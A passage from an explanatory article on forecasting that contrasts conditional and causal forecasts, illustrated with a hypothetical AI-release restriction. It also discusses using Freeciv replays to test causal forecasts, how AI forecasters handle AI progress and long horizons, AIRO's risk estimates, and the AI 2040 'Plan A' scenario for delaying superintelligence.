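|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incident | 40% | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| No incident | 60% | 30% | 0.6% | 1% |

These invented numbers give an overall chance of restriction of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%. An incident has happened in 64% of the futures with a restriction but in only 16% of those without one. The two conditional forecasts are therefore

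risk if a government restricts a release: 0.64 × 6% + 0.36 × 0.6% = 4.1%

risk if none does: 0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 1% = 2.4%.

A minister who compared them would conclude that restrictions are dangerous. To find the effect of the policy, the forecaster has to keep the chance of an incident at 40% and change only the restriction:

risk if governments always restrict: 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 0.6% = 2.8%

risk if they never do: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%.

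Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters might get causal answers by making many conditional forecasts and combining them this way. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Forecasting all of them would be unbearable for people, but an AI system could do it for more money. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a variable that matters. It can also go wrong if the forecaster holds constant something that the policy changes. For example, if restrictions prevented some alarming incidents, the calculation above would understate the restrictions' benefit.

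Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like. Suppose a player wins 120 of 200 games after making an alliance and 90 of 200 without it. The alliance then raises the chance of winning by about 15 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 25, and researchers can compare a forecaster's answer with this estimate. The real world is less predictable than a game with fixed rules, but the experiment may still show whether AI can tell the two kinds of question apart.

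### AI progress and long horizons

Like superforecasters, AI forecasters are weak at forecasting AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one in September, so that forecast gets a log penalty of 3.0.

The institute's researchers said a scenario writer can't avoid this by telling the system to assume that AI will advance quickly and asking what would follow. Given that assumption, the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out the consequences, which the scenario writer needs.

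Many forecasts for 2040 depend on a forecast about AI, even when the question doesn't mention it, so an error about AI can also spread to forecasts on other subjects. For example, FutureSearch's system called halving colds by 2040 an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If the chance were 5% without such AI and 40% with it, a forecaster who saw a 10% chance of it arriving in time to help would answer 8.5%, while one who saw a 50% chance would answer 22.5%.

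Nobody has yet measured how well AI forecasts events decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to forecast them. They would have to remove every hint of those events, since even a few could make the model seem better at forecasting than it is.

Philip Tetlock is involved in another approach, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO). Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that AIRO's AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of different sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The smaller losses are easier to observe and may provide information about the larger ones. But a tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times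 as many people as a thousand, so a system could be well calibrated on the smaller losses and still be badly wrong about the largest.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's next scenario depends on causal claims more than *AI 2027* did. It is dated 9 July 2026 and its PDF edition is 90 pages long, according to Hamamoto's summary, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, who all worked on *AI 2027*, wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

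AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it the same way in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. It would therefore be a mistake to grade it by counting how many of its events happen, as people have done with *AI 2027*. If governments ignore the advice, the story won't come true, but that won't show whether the advice was good.

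The plan still rests on three forecasts: that superintelligence would come around 2030 if nobody intervened, that the two governments could delay it by about ten years, and that the delay would lead to a better outcome. The first can be checked against events if governments do nothing. The 2030 date already looked late by November, when the team shortened its own forecasts.

Hamamoto's title indicates that the piece gives the authors' odds for five plans, labelled A, B, C, D and S. The scenario is connected to Samotsvety through Lifland, who helped write it, but it is unclear whether outside forecasters or AI forecasters supplied or checked any of the numbers.

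The 50% forecast of a restriction on an AI release is for a much smaller step than delaying superintelligence for a decade. In October 2025, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 6% chance that US federal law would prohibit the development of superintelligence by 2029, with individual estimates from 1.5% to 15%. This isn't the probability of Plan A, since the two governments could agree on a delay without such a law. Even if Plan A is unlikely, it could still be worth supporting, depending on how much that support would raise its chances and how much better the world would be if it succeeded.
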